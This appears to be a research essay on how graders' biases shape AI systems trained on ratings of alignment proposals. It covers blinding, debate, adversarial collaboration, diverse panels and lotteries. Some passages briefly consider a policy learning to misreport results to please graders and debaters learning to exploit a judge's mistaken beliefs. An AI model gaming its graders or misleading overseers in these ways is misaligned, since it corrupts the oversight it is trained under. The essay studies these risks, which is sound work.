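A study of human scientists offers some evidence about what a field loses when newcomers defer to its leaders. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They estimated the effect of a death by comparing the changes that followed in 3,076 subfields where these scientists had worked with the changes over the same period in 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died.

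The number of papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Among non-collaborators, the number of papers that ranked in the 1% most cited of their year rose by about 38%, but there was no clear increase in rarely cited ones. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and who addressed its main questions using newer ideas from other areas.

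The leading scientists had seldom blocked these people directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on grant review panels at the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge such prominent figures. A model that had stopped writing unfamiliar proposals would leave a similar gap, even if graders rejected nothing.

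This study is better evidence that leaders influence a field's direction than that they slow science down. The total number of papers in the affected subfields rose by about 5%, which is not clearly different from zero. The newcomers did not publish more overall, so their papers in these subfields probably replaced work they would have done elsewhere. They also did not overturn the subfields' accepted ideas. Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether society gained, and warn against applying the results to fields that work differently from the life sciences.

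Automated research could recover from its leaders' mistakes faster than these subfields did, because a developer can retrain a model on new graders' ratings without waiting for anyone to retire. But it could also recover more slowly, because the subfields recovered through people who had learned their ideas elsewhere. If every developer trained its agents on ratings from the same small community, there would be fewer such outsiders.

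### The case for conservative grading

Most unorthodox ideas fail, so graders who mark them down will usually be right. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the least cited, as well as among the most cited. Bayesian reasoning can also justify a reviewer's scepticism, because an expert's prior often reflects years of evidence that isn't in the proposal.

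Suppose a developer can fund 100 projects, and one in five conventional proposals succeeds but only one in fifty unorthodox ones does. Choosing only conventional proposals would give 20 successes on average, while choosing only unorthodox ones would give two. Choosing only unorthodox proposals would be better only if an unorthodox success were worth more than ten times as much as a conventional one.

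This matters more for AI than for people, because a model can write strange proposals faster than anyone can test them. When Chandra and colleagues asked agents to invent new physics problems, they had the impression that the agents dwelt on details a physicist might find uninteresting. They say they cannot quantify this, and it may partly reflect physicists' habits. But a developer with limited computing power has to choose which proposals to test, and experts' judgement is a reasonable place to start, especially where no benchmark exists for outcome grading.

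Agreement also helps researchers build on each other's work. If two teams use the same definition of deception and the same tests, each can check the other's results and improve on its methods. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may be useful when a field is new, because shared assumptions and methods let progress accumulate. Alignment is a new field with several rival schools, so it might gain from somewhat more agreement.

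But a developer can get most of these benefits without rejecting every unorthodox proposal. In the example with 100 projects, giving ten to unorthodox ideas reduces the expected number of successes from 20 to 18.2 and gives an 18% chance that at least one unorthodox idea succeeds. Whether this is worth it depends on how much such a success would add.

The case for conservative grading is strongest when agents are looking for a method that works, because a failed method contributes little and testing will usually expose the failure. The case is weaker when agents are checking whether a model is safe. A study with an unusual assumption can be valuable even if it discovers nothing new, because it might have caught a danger that all the conventional studies would miss. In the example of the ten studies, it was still worth testing the model against an assumption that graders thought would probably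 fail.

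## Can blinded or adversarial review correct for a grader's beliefs?

Hiding a study's results can stop graders from marking down its methods because they dislike the findings. But blinding cannot hide a proposal's approach, so graders of proposals need a different remedy. The main options are to have them consider the opposing case, either on their own or by listening to a debate. These methods improved people's judgement in some experiments, but none of those experiments involved alignment proposals or trained a model on the resulting ratings.

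### Hiding who did the work

Reviewers often favour well-known authors, and journals can prevent this by removing the names. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied 500 papers submitted to a conference on web search and data mining. For most papers, two reviewers could see the authors' names and two could not. Among reviewers who saw the names, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.63, after adjustment for the blinded reviewers' ratings of the paper. Having an author at a top university multiplied the odds by 1.58, and having one at a top technology company by 2.10.

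These figures may be too high, because the adjustment relies on a rough measure of quality. The two blinded reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.38, so the reliability of their average is about

2 × 0.38 / (1 + 0.38) ≈ 0.55.

Adjusting for this average removes only about 55% of any real difference in quality, so if famous authors wrote better papers, part of that difference would look like favouritism. *The role of author identities in peer review* also mentions published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

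Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided this problem by sending everyone the same finance paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. In the main comparison, 313 reviewers accepted an anonymous invitation and then received a manuscript with one of the two names or neither:

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
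|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions, so his reputation changed how they judged the paper's content. The effect is huge, but it comes from one paper and an unusually famous author. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found much less favouritism when scientists rated abstracts from different countries and institutions.

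Status bias would matter less for training on AI-written proposals, because the same policy writes all of them. The policy could still learn to mention famous researchers or laboratories, but developers could remove those names before grading, much as TIGER rewrites ideas in neutral wording.

An author's name can also reveal their school of thought, so hiding names gives some protection against a grader's loyalties. But the text often reveals the same thing. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified an anonymous paper's author 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier papers. Alignment is such a small field that many graders could probably guess a proposal's school from its first paragraph.

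A developer could also hide whether a person or an AI wrote a proposal, as Si and colleagues did. Hiding the source is unnecessary if graders compare AI proposals only with each other, because a grader who takes one point off every AI proposal doesn't change which one wins. It matters when the training data mix human and AI work, because the reward model could learn to penalise whatever makes a proposal look machine-written.

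### Hiding the result

Registered reports are the best-known form of results-blind review. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) explains that researchers submit their question and planned methods before they run the study. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the study finds. Once the study is done, the reviewers check only whether the researchers followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly.

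Scoring a study's methods before seeing its results targets confirmation bias directly. If Mahoney's reviewers had done this, the two groups would have had no reason to score the methods differently.

But hiding the results also removes the benefit of a grader's correct beliefs. The earlier reviewer who was 90% sure of a hypothesis favoured unsound studies when it was false and sound ones when it was true. Without the results, the reviewer would give every study in that example 50 points, which would remove both the mistaken preference and the useful one. Results-blind grading is therefore most valuable when graders might share a mistaken belief, and it works only if they can tell good studies from bad ones by their methods.

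It also removes a reason for a model to misreport its results, because reporting the result the reviewer expected can't raise a score the reviewer has already set.

Registered reports find positive results far less often than ordinary papers do. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in sport science, where 54% of all hypotheses were supported in registered reports and 79% in ordinary papers, but it covered only ten registered reports.

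Reviewers' decisions probably explain little of the gap in psychology. Suppose that 44% of all studies had positive results. To fill 96% of their papers with positive results, journals would have to publish positive studies about 31 times as often as other studies:

(0.96/0.04) / (0.44/0.56) ≈ 31.

Emerson's medical reviewers recommended the positive version of a trial only about 1.2 times as often as the no-difference version. A preference of that size would raise the share of positive results from 44% to 49%. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as authors never submitting null results, trying several analyses until one gives a positive result, or using registered reports for riskier hypotheses. The first two may be ways of giving reviewers what they want, and a policy trained on grades could learn similar habits.

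Results-blind review does not seem to make research duller. The Center for Open Science describes a study, co-led by Courtney Soderberg, in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 similar papers. On average, they rated the registered reports higher on all 19 criteria, substantially so for rigour but only slightly for the novelty of the question. The study was observational, so more careful researchers may simply have chosen the format. It also covered only published reports, so it can't show which plans reviewers had turned down.

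Researchers don't always keep to their registered plans, either. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy reexamining registered reports* covers a study that found such departures in brain-recording research, and its author concluded that the registered-report format is "not the panacea we were hoping it would be". Departures would be easier to catch in automated research, because developers can keep a full record of what an agent ran.

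To collect ratings this way, a developer would show graders an AI's research question and methods, record their score, and only then reveal the results. The developer would train the reward model on that first score. Graders could still check whether the conclusions follow from the results, but they could not change their score for the methods.

A developer could also measure its graders' bias by repeating Mahoney's experiment on them. It would make a second version of some papers with the opposite results and randomly assign each grader one version. The average difference in methods scores would estimate the graders' shared bias, which the developer could then try to subtract.

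### Why blinding can't hide a paradigm

Hiding results from graders can't correct for their beliefs when they grade a proposal, because it has no results yet. A grader who thinks experiments on present models are useless will mark down a proposal for one as soon as they read what it involves, and removing that information would leave nothing to grade. The same problem arose in Resch's experiment, because no version of the report on the unconventional obesity treatment could have hidden the treatment from reviewers.

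Hiding results could even make graders more cautious about surprising ideas. They would have to judge each study, like the risky hypothesis in the earlier comparison, without the evidence that might have changed their minds.

### Considering the opposite

Since graders will see a proposal's approach, another option is to change how they think about it. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments, one on evidence about social issues and the other on impressions of people's personalities. The experimenters either told participants to consider the opposite possibility or gave them materials that made it more obvious. Both methods corrected the bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This appears to be the research MacCoun described.

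Considering the opposite targets the least defensible part of confirmation bias, which is applying a stricter standard to unwelcome evidence, but its effects vary. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, suppliers' past performance inflated the ratings people gave them. Considering the opposite lowered some of those ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations but made no clear difference to others.

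It might also make people's judgements more moderate without necessarily making them more accurate. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two explanations for why it reduces bias, and either would have this effect. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or they may become less certain and choose something in the middle.

Considering the opposite would do little for training if it shrank all the differences between a grader's ratings equally, including those that reflect real quality. Under the amplification formula, halving every difference is equivalent to doubling β, the weight of the KL penalty. The policy's proposals would narrow less but also improve less, and the developer could get the same result by changing β. The technique helps only if it reduces the bias by more than it reduces the graders' response to quality.

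One form of adversarial review would take little effort to test. Before scoring a proposal, graders who expected it to fail would write down the best reason it might work, and graders who expected it to work would write down the best reason it might fail. The developer could compare their scores with those of graders who received ordinary instructions.

A grader may struggle to make a good case for an unfamiliar approach. Voudouris and colleagues list limited counterfactual reasoning as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. Someone else could supply the arguments. *Enhancing misinformation correction* reports that showing people arguments against a false claim worked better than having them come up with explanations for each possibility in advance.

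### Debate before judges with prior beliefs

In AI debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Its supporters hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge can reach the right answer on questions they couldn't settle alone. Debate may work less well when the judge already believes the false claim.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, show that checking an answer can reinforce what someone already believes. They gave 106 people 48 questions each about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Reliable evidence, properly weighed, should on average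 have made them less confident in the wrong answers.

Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to research. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues tested a minimal debate, in which participants read one AI-written argument for each answer. Participants who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for this kind of debate, but they did not test a longer one in which the debaters reply to each other.

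These participants were misled by their belief that the AI is usually right, not by a view about how to do research. Graders of automated research could easily pick up the same belief, so it would be sensible to have them score an experiment before they read the agent's verdict on it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested a fuller debate with judges who disagreed about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who judged whether specific claims were true, such as a claim about how well cloth masks work. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds and the judge could question both. In others, a single copy argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often judges were right before and after:

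| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. It also did better than the single adviser, though the difference was not statistically significant for sceptics. Much of its advantage came from fewer judges abandoning right answers. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

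Debate was less good at correcting firmly held mistakes, which would do the most damage in training. Judges who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 62% of the time if their confidence was low, but only 33% of the time if it was high.

The experiment may also be an easy test of debate. Mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate before they heard any arguments, so their general views on COVID-19 can't have determined many of their answers. Debate also had a weak competitor, an adviser who was wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges in which a method like debate beat consulting a leading model that argues for the answer it believes.

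A developer could use debate to rate alignment proposals by having two copies of a model each argue for one proposal in a pair, in random order, and letting the grader question both copies before choosing. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes on average. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons would take about 180 hours of graders' time, plus the time to read the proposals. Graders could also argue with each other, as they did in TASTE, but AI debaters can defend an approach that no grader supports.

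### Does a debater learn the judge's beliefs too?

One objection to debate is that if developers reward debaters for persuading the judge, the debaters could learn to appeal to the judge's existing beliefs, just as a research model could learn to appeal to its grader's.

Assigning sides at random removes part of the incentive to match the judge's beliefs. Prendergast's worker can change his report to please the boss, but a debater must defend the answer it is assigned. If it argues for the judge's preferred side half the time, the judge's prior helps it in those debates and hurts it in the rest, so it can raise its overall success rate only by arguing more persuasively for whichever side it has.

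The judge's prior still affects the verdict. Suppose a judge thinks the wrong answer is 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1. If the debate shifts the odds toward the truth by a factor of 3, they fall to 4 to 3, and the judge still thinks the wrong answer is 57% likely. Training could raise or lower that factor. The debater with the wrong answer might learn to remind the judge of reasons for the original belief, which could cut the factor to 2 and leave the judge at 67%. The debater with the right answer might learn which kinds of evidence this judge trusts, which could raise the factor to 6 and leave the judge at 40%.

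The little evidence available is mildly encouraging. Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges that imitated the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they did not, so the profile did not help the debaters mislead the judges. The debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely on rapport or stories. But they had only been prompted, not trained to win, and the AI judges are imperfect substitutes for people, since they agreed with the human judges in only about two-thirds of debates.

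Khan and colleagues' 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. The judges had not read the stories being debated, so they had few beliefs for a debater to exploit. We still need an experiment that trains debaters to win over judges who hold strong, mistaken beliefs.

I am more worried about what trained debaters would leave out. A debater that keeps losing when it questions the judge's assumptions will learn to stop questioning them, even when they are wrong. The judge would then hear arguments about which of two proposals is better by the usual standards, but not about whether those standards make sense.

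A partial correction could be useful if developers do not optimise too hard. Suppose debate halved the 0.6-point preference in the earlier example of two equally good proposals. At β = 0.2, the trained model would be about 4.5 times (exp(0.3/0.2)) as likely to write the favoured proposal as the other, instead of about 20 times. At β = 0.05, the ratio would fall from about 163,000 to about 400, and the model would still almost never write the other proposal.

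### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing theories agree on an experiment and on what each theory predicts before anyone collects the data. This is meant to counter the temptation to reinterpret a theory's predictions after seeing the results, a bias that neither blinding nor debate prevents.

The Cogitate Consortium published a prominent example in *Nature* in 2025, testing two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how a system's parts are connected and locates it mainly toward the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central role. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiments. Researchers committed to neither theory ran them, recording the brain activity of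 256 people as they looked at images.

The results contradicted an important prediction of each theory. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronisation between areas at the back of the brain, but the researchers did not find it. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, but this burst was mostly absent. The results supported other predictions of both theories.

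Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of each emphasised its successful predictions and offered explanations for its failures. After the consortium presented early results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly in response to favourable media coverage of the theory. The collaboration did little to end the dispute, but it gave researchers outside both camps a clear record of which predictions had failed.

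Training on ratings could use such a record even if the graders never changed their minds. Before an agent ran an experiment, two graders from rival schools would agree on how each possible result should affect the agent's score. The result would then determine the reward. This is a form of outcome grading in which neither grader can lower the score afterwards because they disliked the result.

Negotiating a test takes a lot of experts' time, so developers could do it for only a few important disagreements. They could also use the results to check whether a reward model trained on ordinary ratings had favoured the side that turned out to be wrong. But the method requires a test that both sides accept, and some alignment researchers disagree about whether any experiment on current models can settle what much more capable models will do.

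## Would a more diverse panel of graders help?

A more diverse panel would help if its members held different assumptions and training preserved their disagreements. Adding graders from the same school of thought leaves that school's bias in place, and averaging the ratings of rival schools mostly rewards compromises between them.

### Similar graders and different ones

Suppose a grader's rating of a proposal contains two independent errors: a bias common to the grader's whole school, and an error of the grader's own. If each has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, one grader's total error is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 points. Averaging *n* graders from the same school gives

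√(0.3² + 0.3²/*n*),

which is 0.33 points for five graders and never falls below 0.30. Only graders with a different shared bias can lower that limit. The table assumes that each school supplies the same number of graders and that the schools' biases are unrelated:

| Graders | One school | Two schools | Four schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

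Two graders from different schools do as well as an unlimited number from one school, with a total error of 0.30 points. But real schools overlap, and if half the variance of each school's bias is common to the whole field, no mix of schools can bring the error below 0.21 points. TASTE's graders came from only two organisations, so hiring more people like them would mainly remove noise.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for reward models in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Averaging more reward models cancels more of their independent errors, but the policy still learns any bias that remains in the average.

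Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) saw this in practice in *Helping or Herding?*. They averaged the scores of five reward models trained on the same human preferences, differing only in random details of their training. In one test on summaries, those chosen by the average score beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 85% for those chosen by a typical single reward model. But when they trained an assistant on the average, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Lists made up about 8% of both the answers people had preferred and the ones they had rejected, so the raters had shown no preference for lists. Averaging could not remove this mistake because the reward models shared it. Nor could it have removed a bias in the human ratings, because all five models learned from those same ratings.

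### Opposite biases and the middle ground

Even when two schools' biases cancel out, training can still narrow the research. Return to the line of research approaches, on which a grader at position 1 mildly preferred proposals near 1. Add a grader at −1 whose bias is equally strong. The average of their ratings is

*q* − (λ/2)(*d*² + 1).

Apart from a constant, which has no effect on training, this is the rating that a single grader at 0 would give. Two graders at opposite extremes therefore push the policy toward the middle rather than to one side, just as one moderate grader would.

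Other ways of combining the same two ratings give very different results. The table shows how many proposals end up more than one unit from the middle when β = 0.2:

| Method | Proposals far from the middle |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32% |
| Average the two ratings | 11% |
| Use the lower rating | 3% |
| Use the higher rating | 32% |
| Train one policy per grader and use both equally | 27% |

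Proposal quality improves equally under every method because the two graders in this example agree about quality. A developer who recruited graders from both schools and used the lower of their two ratings would get narrower research than one who hired a single moderate grader.

### Champions and vetoes

Funders face the same choice when reviewers disagree. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1, and another 4, 3, 3 and 3. The second has the higher average, 3.25 to 3. The first wins if one strong supporter is enough, but loses if any reviewer can veto a proposal.

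The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds proposals in order of their average score. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to rank projects, four at a time. Each project had a real abstract and randomly assigned scores from an imaginary panel. The researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower if the variance of the scores was 1 higher. If the ratings above were on the NIH's nine-point scale, reversed so that higher is better, the first proposal's extra variance would make up for an average about 0.38 points lower. Its average is only 0.25 points lower, so these researchers would tend to choose it.

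The researchers liked disagreement more when a project was close to their own field. Applying their preferences to several sets of review scores changed the funding decision for 5% of projects, and applying the closer experts' preferences changed it for 10%. However, the researchers were not spending real money and nobody carried out the projects, so the experiment shows what scientists want from a funder but not whether contested projects turn out better.

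*How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review* (Smith, Kennard and colleagues, 2025) found that when reviewers disagree, editors tend to side with the most negative one. If a journal recruited more varied reviewers but its editors kept doing this, it could reject unusual work more often.

Some methods for combining reward models have the same effect. Eisenstein and colleagues tested rules that lower a proposal's score when the models disagree, for example by subtracting the standard deviation from the average. This makes sense if disagreement means that some models are wrong about an unfamiliar text, but if the models represent different schools, it penalises proposals that only one school likes. In their tests, these rules rarely did much better than a plain average.

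A champion rule also has a serious weakness, because a policy has to fool only one grader. If an empty but impressive proposal independently has a 10% chance of fooling each grader, it has a 34% chance of fooling at least one of four. A developer could limit the damage by requiring every proposal to pass a basic check for soundness before a champion can rescue it.

### Keeping disagreement in the reward

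Ordinary reward models don't record which raters disagreed. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trained a single reward model on choices from two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. The model predicted one group's preferences 70% of the time when the groups were the same size, 49% when the other group was twice as large, and 42% when the other group was ten times as large. Below 50%, the model predicted the opposite of the minority's preference more often than not.

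Their alternative is to train a separate reward model for each group, which doesn't require knowing in advance which group each rater belongs to. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that better predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeats. In their experiment, this sorted every rater correctly by the fourth round. They then trained the policy with a max-min objective, which at each step improves the average reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

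The resulting policy beat the starting model on 56% to 60% of comparisons by the minority's standards, while policies trained on ten-to-one data did so on 45% to 46%. But the max-min policy seems to have learned from equal groups, so a fairer comparison is with single-reward policies trained on equal groups, which reached 52% to 54%. With only 50 test prompts, the remaining advantage could be noise. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, noise-free experiment in which separating the groups raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and shrank the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

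These are tests of fairness between groups, and a policy can treat two schools fairly without producing research that either would choose. Suppose nine out of ten graders are at 1 on the line of approaches and the tenth is at −1. Before training, 16% of proposals lie below −1. Training on the average rating with β = 0.2 cuts that share to 1%. A max-min objective, which gives the two groups equal weight, raises it to 6% but still pulls the policy toward the middle. Training a separate policy for each group and using both equally keeps the share at 13%.

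*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a similar approach, mixture sampling, which preserves a population's diversity over repeated use. It suits research well because a developer needs many proposals and doesn't need everybody to accept each one. Mixture sampling would work much like the experiment that gave each agent a different research direction, except that the directions would come from graders with different views.

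Separate reward models take more resources to train, and *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether max-min training still protects a minority that supplies very little data. This matters for alignment, where some schools have only a handful of members. But each of TIGER's reward models learned from one person's 2,000 ratings, so even a tiny school could supply enough data if one member had the time. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a method that needs fewer resources. It learns a few basic reward functions from everyone's choices, then estimates how much weight each person gives each function.

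An algorithm that sorts graders by their choices could also easily separate the wrong groups. The biggest division might be between people who like detailed proposals and people who like short ones. A developer who wants to preserve schools of thought should ask graders directly about their assumptions, such as whether we can learn much about far more capable models from experiments on present ones.

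### Discussion and agreement

Graders could also discuss their differences before giving final scores. This can correct mistakes, but it can also lead people to abandon unusual opinions.

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested how seeing other people's scores affected evaluators in two medical research competitions. The 369 evaluators scored proposals and then, in most cases, saw made-up scores presented as those of other reviewers. Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Evaluators who had seen lower scores also focused more on the proposal's weaknesses in their written comments.

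The difference between these two effects may be smaller than it looks. Evaluators who gave a very high score could only see lower ones, and those who gave a very low score could only see higher ones. Evaluators with middle scores could see either, and they lowered their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 points after seeing higher ones. The experiment is better evidence that people move toward the group, since almost everyone who changed a score moved it in that direction. Developers should therefore record each grader's first score before showing them anyone else's.

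TASTE's graders discussed their reasons and scores in pairs. To see whether this helped, Baig and colleagues compared each grader's preferences with those of the two graders in the other pair. This is a sensible test because partners who had merely persuaded each other would not agree more with people outside their conversation.

| Preferences | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
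| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strongly confident only | 59% | 68% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose to 68% only when Baig and colleagues combined discussion with the filter for strong confidence. Averaging a confident grader's first score with their partner's gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging did not. But the 68% comes from 65 comparisons and is uncertain by at least 11 points either way, so even the rise from 59% could be due to chance.

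The filter also discarded most of the panel's preferences, keeping only the 58 of 328 in which graders were strongly confident after discussion. One researcher supplied 30 of these and three supplied none. If the confident graders also have the strongest commitments, the filter could increase confirmation bias, which MacCoun found to be most robust among people with extreme views.

Selecting labels because other graders agree with them also favours the largest school. Suppose nine-tenths of a large pool of graders belong to one school. When they compare its proposal with an equally good one from a rival school, members of each school prefer their own 80% of the time. A randomly chosen grader then favours the larger school's proposal with probability

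0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

If the developer keeps a label only when a second random grader agrees, the larger school wins

0.74² / (0.74² + 0.26²) ≈ 89%

of the labels that remain. This squares the odds, which doubles the difference in reward that a standard reward model learns. It therefore has the same effect as halving β. If the schools were equally large, the split would be 50% before and after the filter, so developers should balance the panel before they filter its labels.

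Baig and colleagues had good reason to select labels that other people would confirm, because a benchmark needs reliable answers, but training data can include real disagreements. A developer could use discussion to find misreadings and missing background knowledge, let graders correct those, and keep any remaining disagreement with a record of who held which view.

### The cost in expertise

A varied panel may include people who know less about each proposal. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies give researchers proposals from their own narrow areas, partly to reduce disagreements about how well a technique will work. This would probably make the grades better informed, but the people most invested in each approach would be grading it.

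Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH evaluators were better at judging the quality of projects in their own area but also more biased about them. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so Li warns that choosing only impartial evaluators may lower the quality of funded research. According to a later paper's summary of Li's results, an applicant's chance of a grant rose by 2.2% for each additional permanent panel member who had cited the applicant's work.

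This bias favours familiar work, but in the medical school experiment on novelty, the closest evaluators gave the lowest scores. That experiment measured closeness by topic rather than by citations, and people who work on the same topic may belong to rival schools of thought.

That later paper, *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* by Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), gives more direct evidence about schools of thought. It covers 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. The researchers measured how many steps separated a reviewer from a manuscript's authors in a network linking people who had written papers together. Each step closer raised the reviewer's score by about 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

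Reviewers who had never written with a manuscript's authors but shared a co-author with them gave higher scores than more distant reviewers, though neither group had much to gain. Favours between friends could explain the scores of close colleagues but would not easily explain this difference, so Teplitskiy and colleagues think the main cause is that connected scientists tend to share views about theory and method. They can't say whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh, because they had no separate measure of quality. Either way, excluding an author's friends would not remove the bias, and the researchers recommend choosing reviewers from different professional networks.

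A diverse panel can be more accurate even if the added graders know much less about the subject. In the example at the start of this section, four graders from one school had a total error of 0.34 points. Replacing two of them with outsiders whose individual errors are twice as large, but whose school has an unrelated bias, reduces the error slightly, to 0.32. With 20 graders, replacing half reduces it from 0.31 to 0.24, because averaging removes most of the outsiders' extra noise. Reward models are trained on hundreds or thousands of ratings, so their developers have more reason to accept noisy outsiders than a funder with four reviewers does.

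The calculation fails if the outsiders share a bias of their own. For example, people who don't know a technique may all miss the same subtle flaw. One solution is to have specialists check whether a proposal is technically sound and have a mixed panel judge whether it is worth pursuing.

### Reserved places and lotteries

A developer can also protect unfamiliar research by limiting how many decisions the panel makes, for example by reserving some places for proposals that most graders would reject.

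Suppose a developer trains one policy on ratings from the grader at 1 and another on ratings from the grader at −1, then takes 90% of proposals from the first and 10% from the second. At β = 0.2, the share of proposals below −1 rises from 0.6% to about 3%. The benefit is larger when training is more intense. At β = 0.05, the first policy would write fewer than one such proposal in a million, but the 10% from the second policy would keep the overall share at about 3.5%. Taking that 10% from the original untrained model instead would also preserve variety, but those proposals would be much worse.

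Another option is a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove weak proposals and chance decides among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support potentially transformative research. In a 2020 survey by Liu and colleagues, 63% of the 126 applicants who replied found a lottery acceptable for these grants, but only 40% supported lotteries for other grants. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its reviewers can't choose between proposals near the funding line.

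These schemes show that funders can run lotteries and that many applicants will accept them, but there is little evidence on whether they lead to better research. Carson and colleagues say the ideal test would randomly assign applications to different decision rules and follow the results for many years, which they consider politically infeasible for a large public agency. They mention a related experiment on decision rules that Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running with the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

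In training, developers could imitate a partial lottery by giving the same reward to every proposal above a pass mark. Under the amplification formula, two equally likely proposals that both passed would remain equally likely, even if the graders preferred one of them. The graders' bias would still decide cases close to the mark, and training would not reward the policy for improving a proposal that already passes. A pass mark is therefore most useful where graders can recognise bad research but can't reliably rank good research.

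A lottery can also test the graders' judgment. If agents carry out a random sample of proposals, including some the panel rejected, the developer can compare the results with the ratings. Agents can finish many experiments in days, so a developer could run this test far sooner than a public funder. The test would work only for proposals whose results people can check, but it could show which schools' graders had been too harsh and how much weight their ratings should get in the next round of training.
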